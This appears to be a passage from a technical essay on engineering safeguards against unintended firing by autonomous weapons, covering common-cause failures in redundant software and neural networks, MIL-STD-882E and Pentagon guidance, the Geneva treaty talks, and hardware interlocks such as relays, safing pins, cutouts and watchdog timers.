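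The software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the programmers had not protected this conversion against overflow. They had written the software for Ariane 4, which built up horizontal velocity only a fifth as fast. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The backup shut down 36.7 seconds after engine ignition began, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working backup to switch to.

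The designers had planned for random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and use the other. But both units were measuring the same flight and doing the same calculation, so for this fault b was 1 and the spare gave no protection.

A fail-safe firing circuit could survive this kind of shared crash, because both units would release their switches and the gun would stop. A rocket in flight has no equivalent safe state. The active unit on Ariane also sent a diagnostic pattern over the data bus, which was worse than going silent because the main computer read the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a nonexistent error. Two identical monitors on a weapon could likewise make the same mistake and both allow a shot, which fail-safe wiring would not catch.

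### Programs that different people wrote

One remedy is to have a different team write the backup program, an approach called N-version programming. It relies on the teams making mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on a weapons-related problem.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from one specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each wrote a program that decided, from up to 100 radar points, whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the study. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

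Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program failed on all of them too, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. Other pairs never failed together. An error in any of 241 results counted as a failure. Most of those results were intermediate, so many failures might not have changed the launch decision.

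The students' programs could fail on the same inputs even if no one copied, because some cases are harder than others. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. When the points are in line, the angle used in the calculation can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Suppose one case in 100 is hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one case in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee had published a general mathematical treatment of such coincident errors in 1985.

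The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They objected that the experiment was a small class project with a casual programming process and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

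In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not tested for this. They noted that their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to the reply, also found that failures were not independent.

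Knight and Leveson have the better statistical case. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but their critics produced no measurement to show it. Extra versions did help in the experiment, where the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 for a single program to 4 in 100,000 for a majority vote among three. But it would be a mistake to multiply failure rates together and promise a customer the result. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

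AI coding agents have since made extra versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents wrote in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same error, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

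Majority voting among three programs again helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which any two good ones could outvote. Voting helped much less when programs shared the same mistakes, and the worst 5% of the three-program groups still failed on 419 cases each.

A system can also compare the outputs of two programs and go to a safe state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when this happened. On a weapon, the same comparison could block the firing signal. It would catch an error in one program but not the same error in both.

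### Networks trained on similar data

Designers may most want a second check on target recognition, but an independent one is hard to get. Modern recognition programs are neural networks that learn from example images, and two companies can build different networks but train them on much the same images.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often object-detection networks fail together on images from a driving simulator. One network got about 19% of detections wrong, counting both missed objects and false alarms. When it was paired with another network from the same family, both were wrong on about 15%. Pairing it with a network of a different design reduced that to about 10%, and using five different networks reduced it to about 4%. If the errors were independent, two networks would have reached 4%.

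If the partner errs about as often as the original, the beta-factor formula with these results gives a b of about 0.75 for a partner from the same family and a little over 0.4 for one with a different design. Both are far above the 0.05 in the worked example. These figures are a best case, because they hold only if some rule always picks the network that is right.

However, the five networks were all correct on only 63% of detections, so a weapon that needed all five to agree would often fail to engage legitimate targets.

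Changing the classifier does not help when the image is ambiguous. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten different kinds of classifier, some of them not neural networks, to identify land cover in a remote-sensing image of farmland. In all five runs, all ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels, about 3% of the test pixels. The paper attributes this to types of ground cover that the sensor could not tell apart.

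A person looking at the same image may also be fooled. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found that five networks all misclassified many of the same skin images, significantly more than expected by chance. They showed a sample of these images to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the doctors' agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.08, compared with 0.61 on images all the networks got right. Blurred images explain part of the difference. An operator who approves targets from the weapon's own video feed is in a similar position to those doctors, so their approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

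*FailBench* (2026) had more encouraging results. It tested models that judge whether a robot has completed its task, and found that they mostly failed on different examples. Their average overlap was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical errors. But combining the best three raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate language models were, the more their errors agreed, though this need not hold for image recognition. Updating networks after deployment can also make their errors more similar. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) found that three differently designed detectors tended to get worse at the same categories of object after further training on a narrow set of images.

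A different kind of sensor can help more than another network. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen or delayed data can defeat this backup before the software combines the readings. Calibration errors can shift an object's apparent position while every sensor still appears to be working. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can also both miss a stationary object because their software has trouble separating it from the background.

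### A backup that works by a different method

The most reliable way to reduce the fraction of failures that two safeguards share is to build a backup that works on a different principle. Ariane 5's automatic self-destruct, for example, did not rely on the rocket's guidance units. It triggered when the boosters tore away from the core and broke the links between them, and it worked as intended on a flight where both guidance units had failed.

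On the sentry vehicle, steel end-stops like those in dispute at Lohatla could back up the program's list of forbidden directions. The stops have no clock, compiler or data bus and don't need to recognise anything, so a software fault that swings the gun towards the barracks cannot move them.

The backup need not be as reliable as the program. Suppose the program fails once in 1,000 demands and the blocks once in 100, perhaps because bolts work loose, and that a shared cause disables both once in a million. Both then fail together about 11 times in a million demands. Two copies of the program, with 5% of their failures shared, would fail together about 51 times in a million. The blocks are therefore a better backup than a second copy of the program, provided that causes that disable both the program and the blocks really are that rare.

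Electronic safeguards can apply the same idea less completely. For example, American fuze guidance calls for at least two dissimilar kinds of logic when every safety feature is electronic (Hughes, 2011, *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*).

Mechanical parts can also fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Steel blocks and a program can fail together if the fitter who bolts on the blocks and the programmer who enters the forbidden directions use the same wrong site plan. Someone should therefore check the blocks' position against the ground itself, by turning the unloaded gun to each limit and looking along the barrel.

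## What standards, directives and treaty talks require

A designer who wants steel end-stops on the sentry vehicle may have to justify their weight and cost to a customer, which is easier with a requirement to cite. American standards and policies give designers a method for deciding how much protection a weapon needs, but mostly let them choose the device. International talks have not yet produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons.

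### How MIL-STD-882E grades a hazard

The main American safety standard for weapons is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers all defence equipment, including software. Its definitions and general requirements are mandatory when a contract invokes it.

Engineers first write down how they will manage safety, then list the hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Engineers grade each hazard, choose and apply fixes, and verify that the fixes work. An official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Engineers can reopen the assessment if accidents are reported from the field.

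The grade combines a mishap's severity and probability. A Catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal one could make people miss days of work, and a Negligible one would cause no missed days.

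The scale does not distinguish between one death and many. A gun that could kill one soldier and a swarm of drones that could kill 200 are both graded Catastrophic, so a designer has to separately assess what Scharre called damage potential.

Probability runs from Frequent to Improbable over the life of one item, with a second description for a whole fleet. A Remote mishap is unlikely to happen to any one vehicle, but someone who runs the fleet can reasonably expect to see it. The two together give a risk level:

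| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level affects who may accept the risk, and a representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High one. Shared failures can raise the level, so an analyst who wrongly assumes that safeguards fail independently can report one that is too low. Suppose two safeguards have to stop a fatal shot 100 times during a sentry vehicle's life, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, the chance that both ever fail together is about one in 10,000. Under the example figures in the standard's appendix, that probability is Remote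 and the risk is Serious. If 5% of their failures have a shared cause, the chance rises to about one in 200, which is Occasional, and the risk is High.

### Fixes in order of preference

Engineers then look for ways to reduce the risk. The standard ranks the options by effectiveness, and designers should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not do enough. If the hazard is that the sentry vehicle might shoot at a barracks 600 metres away, the options could be:

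1. Remove the hazard by choosing another design. The vehicle could carry cameras and no gun.
2. Change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe. The gun could use ammunition that cannot reach the barracks.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that blocks shots in that direction, or steel end-stops.
4. Provide warnings, such as a siren that sounds whenever the gun has power.
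5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Orders could keep people indoors during patrols.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last option alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. The procedure that the Yuugiri's gunnery officer skipped falls under that option, while an interlock ranks two steps higher.

An operator's stop button is harder to classify because the circuit behind it is a device, but it does nothing until a person notices the problem and responds as trained. A designer who counts the button as an engineered feature is rating the operator's attention above the level the standard assigns to training.

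Engineers may classify a hazard as Eliminated only when the mishap has become impossible. Training and warnings cannot justify that classification, and end-stops would not either, because their bolts can work loose.

### How the standard grades software

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of similar relays, but no such records exist for a newly written program. The standard therefore requires them to assess software by the control it has over hazardous hardware and the harm it could do. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, explains the sequence. Five control categories and four severities form a matrix, which gives each function a criticality index, and the index sets the minimum checking required. An index of 1 is the most demanding:

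| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, with redundant, independent protection for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
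| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Semi-autonomous" here describes one software function. In Directive 3000.09 it describes a weapon whose operator selects the targets, so the same weapon can be semi-autonomous under one document and autonomous under the other.

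At index 1, the team must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. If the team does not finish the index 1 tasks, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

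In the simplest version of the sentry vehicle, one program selects the target, turns the gun and switches on the firing circuit. Nothing else can prevent a bad shot, so the firing function is in category 1. A bad shot could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic and the index is 1.

The designer then adds an interlock, a separate unit with its own sensor on the barrel, which keeps the firing circuit open unless the gun is pointing in a permitted direction. Because the interlock checks the direction before the shot, it has time to act, and the function moves to category 2 for the hazard of firing in a forbidden direction. But the index is still 1, because categories 1 and 2 share that index when the severity is Catastrophic. If the vehicle carried only a smoke-grenade launcher, and the worst likely outcome was a Critical injury, the same interlock would change the index from 1 to 2.

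Category 3 requires more than one interlock. The program may only request a shot, and a second controller must complete the command by closing another switch. Each hazardous condition also needs redundant, independent protection. The interlock and the end-stops could provide it for shots in the wrong direction. The designer could add a timer that limits each burst and a separate power cut-off for a gun that keeps firing after its command has ended. The index then falls to 2, and the team no longer has to analyse the firing program's code.

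The designer has to grade the interlock too. A part that protects against a Catastrophic hazard can be a safety-critical item, and the standard classifies complex programmable logic chips as software. An interlock made of relays and a position switch avoids a second round of software analysis, which gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep the interlock simple.

The index determines how thoroughly a team must look for errors, but it does not give a failure rate. It is also poorly suited to learned target recognition, which may have no written specification to analyse. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) warned that the techniques behind these tasks would probably become insufficient for autonomous functions.

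### The version in force and the NATO guidance

The 2012 text is still current, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated September 27, 2023, as the most current version. The Pentagon issued the change as part of its plan to reduce harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing by two of its safety officials. A technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the officials were considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if senior officials approved a revision.

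NATO has guidance on munition software, AOP-52. A reference list from the US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center lists it as *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* and dates Edition 1 to November 29, 2016. The American standard cited an AOP-52 in 2012, so the 2016 document was not the first with that number. The standard incorporates the parts of AOP-52 it refers to, and its own text takes precedence if the two conflict. Fuzes have separate standards, and so does re-safing, in JOTP-057 and STANAG 4809.

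### What the 2021 guide recommends for uncrewed systems

The 2021 guide applies MIL-STD-882E, a general standard, to uncrewed vehicles and weapons. It contains 36 precepts: nine for programme managers, 12 for operation and 15 for design. A programme may depart from these recommendations, but it should document an engineering reason, and the official responsible for accepting risk should approve any added risk.

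The US Department of Defense's precepts on weapon control come closest to describing a stop mechanism. They say a design should have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch or shot by itself. Firing should require two messages in the right order, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a distinct action by whoever controls the weapon. The launching vehicle should not send both messages. This protects against a wrong but well-formed command, because a single faulty program on board cannot complete the sequence.

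This precept also makes a fully autonomous weapon difficult to design. A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive either message, and the precept does not allow it to generate both itself. However, another precept allows a weapon to fire with the consent of a "control entity", which can be authorised software if an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand. In one of the guide's examples, the launch counts as authorisation to engage. A designer could satisfy both precepts by having the operator send the arming message as the drone enters its area and letting the drone generate the firing message. The arming message should expire, because the situation may have changed an hour after the operator consented. The guide recommends considering time limits on safety-significant commands and setting an expiry time on the authorisation to attack chosen targets.

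Officials also advised that a recognition network may help to search for and identify targets, but that the separate function that engages and fires "should not be AI controlled". They also recommended that AI be unable to bypass a munition's arming safety features. A simpler recommendation is to isolate the weapon from the vehicle's power until someone intends to fire, so that a short circuit cannot set it off, whatever the software is doing.

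The guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in a depot but safe during an attack. People should treat the vehicle as unsafe until they have verified otherwise, including after it has been out of sight or out of contact. The vehicle should start up in a safe state, and a restart should not move it or release energy that could hurt the people servicing it. This matters when a watchdog restarts a crashed computer, because a stored firing command might otherwise survive the restart.

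If a vehicle unexpectedly loses contact for longer than a set time, it should enter a preconfigured safe state, and the operator's display should report the loss at once. The vehicle needs to distinguish this from a planned silence. It should not select and attack any target that a human has not already chosen. The designer has to work out the safe state in advance, and the guide gives examples of what happens otherwise. An aircraft with no return point in its navigation software would keep flying until it was out of range. An uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

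In one of the guide's examples, an aircraft receives an order to fire just before it loses its link. The guide recommends that the aircraft and its weapons default to "the planned or expected state" when contact returns. That state is unclear here, because the operator who gave the order may expect the aircraft to fire, but an operator who has since seen civilians arrive will expect the weapon to be locked. Cancelling any unfinished firing command when the link fails would better prevent unintended engagements, but the aircraft would then fail to attack some legitimate targets.

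In line with the main lesson of common-cause failures, the guide recommends that the abort function be separate from the AI software, so that it can override anything in that software that would prevent termination. The function "may require a separate command pathway". If one vehicle in a group ignores a stop command sent to all of them, the operator should be able to abort that vehicle individually. The guide also suggests requiring two actions in a fixed order to operate the kill switch, to prevent accidental stops. However, a fast gun would keep firing during the time the extra action takes.

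### How the guide changed from 2007

The US Department of Defense's earlier guidance, the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), defined an uncrewed system as one designed to return or be recoverable, and excluded missiles. A loitering munition that dives on its target fits that definition poorly. The 2021 precept on safe recovery applies only "if recovery is intended", which allows for weapons not meant to return.

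The 2007 guide had 30 precepts, including five for operation, compared with 12 in 2021. None of those five covered an operator's ability to abort a mission, though the guide listed an emergency stop among its safety concerns and the abort of a weapon release among the issues for designers. Several ideas have survived almost unchanged, including the rule to treat a vehicle as unsafe until someone has verified its state. In the 2007 guide's comparison with more than 115 existing policy and guidance documents, 12 of its precepts, including that rule, appeared in neither department-wide nor service policy.

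By 2018 officials thought the guidance had fallen behind. Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, wrote that AI was advancing faster than expected and with less assurance of safety. They named six areas without meaningful safety guidance, including fail-safe autonomy. Their draft said the operator "must have the ability" to end the mission, but the final text three years later weakened "must" to "should" and added "if appropriate and feasible". The precept on taking manual control was weakened in the same way.

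The softer wording has a reasonable engineering justification, since some weapons, such as a missile without a radio receiver, could not meet an absolute rule. But the guide does not define "feasible", so a programme that leaves out a separate receiver because of its cost could use the same wording as one whose weapon has no room for it. The requirement to document a reason helps because it gives reviewers something to challenge.

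### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American programmes must follow Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and makes MIL-STD-882E the basis for system safety. Weapons must undergo realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. Their controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

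The directive's closest equivalent to an automatic stop is its rule that a weapon must end an engagement or consult its operator if it cannot stay within its commander's limits. But the directive does not specify what should detect that the weapon has reached a limit. If the control program does this, a fault in that program can disable the limit too. A weapon that has lost its communications link cannot consult its operator, so it can only end the engagement. A missile in flight needs some physical means of doing so, which the directive does not prescribe.

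It also does not require an independent hardware stop. A deactivation button that relied on the control program could arguably meet the wording on operator procedures. A good hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E should expose that weakness, and the 2021 guide recommends a separate path. Whether the weapon gets a separate path therefore depends on how well the analysts work and whether the official who accepts the risk sends the design back.

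Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design can end engagements as required and, before fielding, that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Rapid reprogramming is too slow to stop a first accident, though it can prevent another, and each software change can introduce new faults. The directive therefore requires further testing after changes to show that they have not degraded critical safety features.

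Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by attacking objects rather than people. This exemption appears to cover guns like the Phalanx, which fired on friendly forces in 1991 and 1996. Exempt weapons must still meet the general design and testing rules. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The design rules would still apply to those weapons, but three senior officials would no longer have to verify that the weapons meet them.

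The update the White House ordered in June 2026 would be a natural place to require a shutdown mechanism that works without the main computer.

### The treaty talks

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They agreed that states should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The wording closely resembles one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives deactivation only as an example.

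States are negotiating binding rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some mines. In a 2023 report, the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Designers can build in these limits, but the report does not specify a mechanism. Older treaties on mines and torpedoes require some weapons to become harmless by themselves.

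A review conference met in Geneva from November 16, 2026. Governments were due to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

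The UN treaty talks in Geneva collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21, after an all-night session, according to the most detailed account, a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference then adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

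More than 100 states wanted a new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted countries to negotiate a treaty within a year. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia for the outcome, while Stanciuc and the Guardian single out Russia for blocking the mandate. The accounts are compatible because both governments opposed binding rules going into the conference, and Russia's objections were the ones the final session could not overcome. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the United States has preferred voluntary commitments such as the Political Declaration.

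The treaty supporters' case is stronger on shutdown requirements. Existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but it does not require an autonomous weapon to have a shutdown mechanism that still works after a software crash. A treaty could require one for every manufacturer, including those in countries with no equivalent of MIL-STD-882E.

A treaty would help only if its definitions were sound. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody could terminate them once they had started. A treaty using that definition would not cover any weapon with an off switch, even if the switch were unreliable.

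## Hardware interlocks between the control computer and the weapon

American guidance recommends at least two independent features that can each prevent a shot. Usually, the control computer can only request fire, and the firing energy goes through a separate path that needs its own permission. On the sentry vehicle, two switches could be wired in series between the battery and the gun. The control program would close the first, and a unit outside the program's control would close the second. If the program orders a shot by mistake, the gun will not fire unless the second switch is also closed.

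NASA has a similar rule for safety-critical software, under which no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) adds that if a function such as releasing an air-launched weapon needs two or more signals, they must not all come from the same output register. An output register is a small memory location that drives a computer's output wires, so one wrong number in it could supply every signal at once.

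A switch is an interlock only if it directly interrupts the energy to the weapon, so a switch marked "safe" that only sends a message to the control program is not an interlock.

*System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024) is a patent for a robotic weapon station that fires only when three signals are present. One enables the robotic mode, a second arms the weapon from a hardware switch at the operator's position, and a third pulls the trigger from the targeting computer. A severe fault on a channel turns off its signal. According to the patent, "unintended firing will not happen" whatever errors occur. That is too strong, because all three signals meet in one fire control unit, and a fault there could defeat all three. The operator also relies on images and labels from the targeting computer to approve each target.

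### Why firing should need power

If the sentry gun's second switch is a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet, a designer can wire it in two ways. In the first design, the firing circuit is closed only while the relay receives power. In the second, the circuit stays closed unless the relay receives power.

The relay should need power to permit fire, not to prevent it. Both designs pass a bench test, but a wire to the relay may later break. If the relay needs power to permit fire, the gun can't fire, and the crew finds out the next time they try it. If it needs power to prevent fire, nobody notices the break until someone presses the stop button and the gun keeps firing. A blown fuse, a flat battery or a loose connector would have the same effect.

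The first design, a relay that closes only when powered, can still fail dangerously. A damaged cable may touch a live one and power the relay. The relay's contacts may also weld together when they interrupt a heavy current, because the arc between them can melt their surfaces, and the relay then stays closed without power. One remedy is to put two relays in series, each with a second set of contacts, mechanically linked to the first, that shows whether the relay has opened. A checking circuit withholds permission until both relays have opened.

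Checking the relays for welding matters as much as having a second one. If each relay has a 10% chance of welding during a year and nobody checks them, there is about a 1% chance that both have welded by the end of it. If the circuit checks them every day and the crew replaces any welded relay, the chance that both weld on the same day during the year is about 3 in 100,000. That figure assumes the relays fail independently, but a single surge of current could weld both at once.

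### Master-arm and hold-to-run switches

A master-arm switch connects the firing circuits to their power supply. A person turns it on, often with a key or after lifting a cover, and while it is off no command from the computer can fire the weapon. Once it is on, it no longer blocks a faulty command, and an autonomous weapon may patrol for hours in that state. The US Department of Defense advised in 2021 that crews load and energise an uncrewed system's weapons as late as possible. The firing circuits stay powered if the switch's contacts stick closed or somebody forgets to turn it off. The "safe" light should therefore respond to the voltage in the firing circuits, because the position of the handle doesn't show whether the contacts have opened.

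A hold-to-run switch gives permission only while a person presses it. A frightened person may clench their hand instead of letting go, so handheld controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch that gives permission only in the middle position. The switch fails if a contact sticks or the user tapes it down. Taping it down is tempting when a job takes hours, so the switch suits loading, maintenance and test firing better than a long patrol. Over a radio link, the weapon would have to receive a new "still pressed" signal several times a second, and every interruption would withdraw permission.

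### Safing pins and the Forrestal fire

A safing pin is a removable pin that blocks a moving part or interrupts a firing circuit. While it is in place, neither a software fault nor a power surge can move the part or complete the circuit. The pin can fail if it breaks or is put in the wrong hole, and if the crew forgets to take it out, the weapon will not work. It gives no protection after the crew removes it, so the timing of its removal is critical.

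On July 29, 1967, the American aircraft carrier Forrestal was off Vietnam, preparing to launch a 24-plane strike. As the pilot of a parked F-4 fighter switched from external to internal electrical power, a Zuni rocket fired from the plane, crossed the flight deck and ruptured another aircraft's fuel tank. The fire and explosions killed 134 of the crew, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft, according to the Naval Safety Command. It attributes the rocket's firing to a power surge, while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-6* describes multiple electrical malfunctions.

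Two safeguards should have kept stray current away from the rocket. The crew was supposed to plug in the cable between the launcher and the aircraft just before take-off. Most people took this to mean on the catapult, where a rocket fired by accident would fly out to sea. A pin also blocked the firing current and was supposed to stay in until seconds before launch. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* reports that the deck crew unofficially did both steps early to save time. According to In Compliance Magazine, a weapons loader had connected the cable and removed the pin on this F-4 before engine start, and the pilot did not know about the pin.

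The surge had the same effect as a wrong order from a computer. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule led the crew to disable both safeguards, which makes this a common-cause failure, even though a cable and a pin looked independent. A second pin that the same people removed at the same time would have added little. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)* says the investigation report cited errors in the rocket's safety checks but held nobody on board directly responsible. A better interlock would have required a condition that existed only on the catapult, so that the crew could not satisfy it early.

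### Firing cutouts

A firing cutout keeps a gun from shooting in forbidden directions. In a mechanical cutout, a shaped track on the mount opens a switch in the firing circuit whenever the barrel enters a forbidden sector. The switch therefore responds to the mount's real position, even if the program has calculated a different one. The gun can still turn through the sector and resume firing on the far side, whereas an end-stop blocks the movement.

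The cutout must act before the sentry gun reaches the forbidden sector, because the gun can keep turning while it stops firing. If it turns at 60 degrees a second and takes a twentieth of a second to stop firing, it swings another three degrees, which moves the point of impact about 31 metres at a range of 600 metres. The forbidden sector therefore needs a margin of at least three degrees on each side, plus an allowance for the spread of the shots.

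An interlock that blocks fire in certain directions can also protect the wrong place. The 2021 guide from the US Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed system that used an incorrect no-fire area and shot into its own structure. A mechanical track measures direction relative to the vehicle, so it can reliably protect the vehicle's own antenna, but it protects a barracks only while the vehicle stays parked at the angle for which engineers set the track. End-stops have the same limitation.

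Some forbidden areas also change within seconds. In another of the guide's examples, a self-defence weapon opened fire just after the launch of an offensive one, and the two weapons collided. Preventing this requires a forbidden area that moves with the outgoing weapon, which a fixed track can't provide. The designer therefore has to use a computer again, preferably not the one that aims the gun.

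### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer cuts power to the firing circuit when the control program stops resetting it. But as the stuck machine gun showed, a working routine may keep resetting the timer while another part of the program holds the gun on. The 2010 Department of Defense handbook therefore allows the reset command only in the program's main loop, so a program stuck in an inner loop cannot keep sending it. The watchdog must keep working if the processor's clock fails. It must also put the system into a known safe state, because nobody can be sure what outputs a stuck program has left on.

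A program that runs several tasks at once needs a stricter test. If the sentry vehicle runs five tasks, each can set a marker when it completes a cycle. The main loop resets the watchdog only when it finds all five markers, then clears them. If the tracking task crashes, its marker stays missing and the resets stop, even though the other four tasks still work.

Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Part 4* describes watchdogs with a separate clock, a time window and checks that parts of the program run in the right order. A time window might accept a reset only between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the last one. A runaway program that sends a reset every two milliseconds would then trip the watchdog, as would one that sends none. Like the simpler watchdog, these versions cannot catch a wrong but well-formed command. Catching one requires a unit that checks the software's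 behaviour.

According to In Compliance Magazine, watchdogs began as separate chips beside the processor, but designers now sometimes build them into the microcontroller they monitor. This saves space, but one voltage spike can then damage both. For a firing circuit, the separate chip is worth its small cost. The watchdog can also fail unnoticed, so the program should withhold the reset at each start-up, with the gun unloaded, to check that the firing circuit loses power.

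### Emergency-stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. It was not meant for weapons, but its distinctions are useful for them:

| Category | What happens | Gun mount | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Suits the firing circuit, and a light mount with brakes that springs apply when power fails | Suits a slow ground vehicle with spring brakes |
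| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | Suits a heavy mount that would otherwise coast | Suits most ground vehicles and boats |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | Ordinary pauses only | Ordinary pauses only |

Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops. In category 2 the motors still have power, so a later fault could start the machine again.

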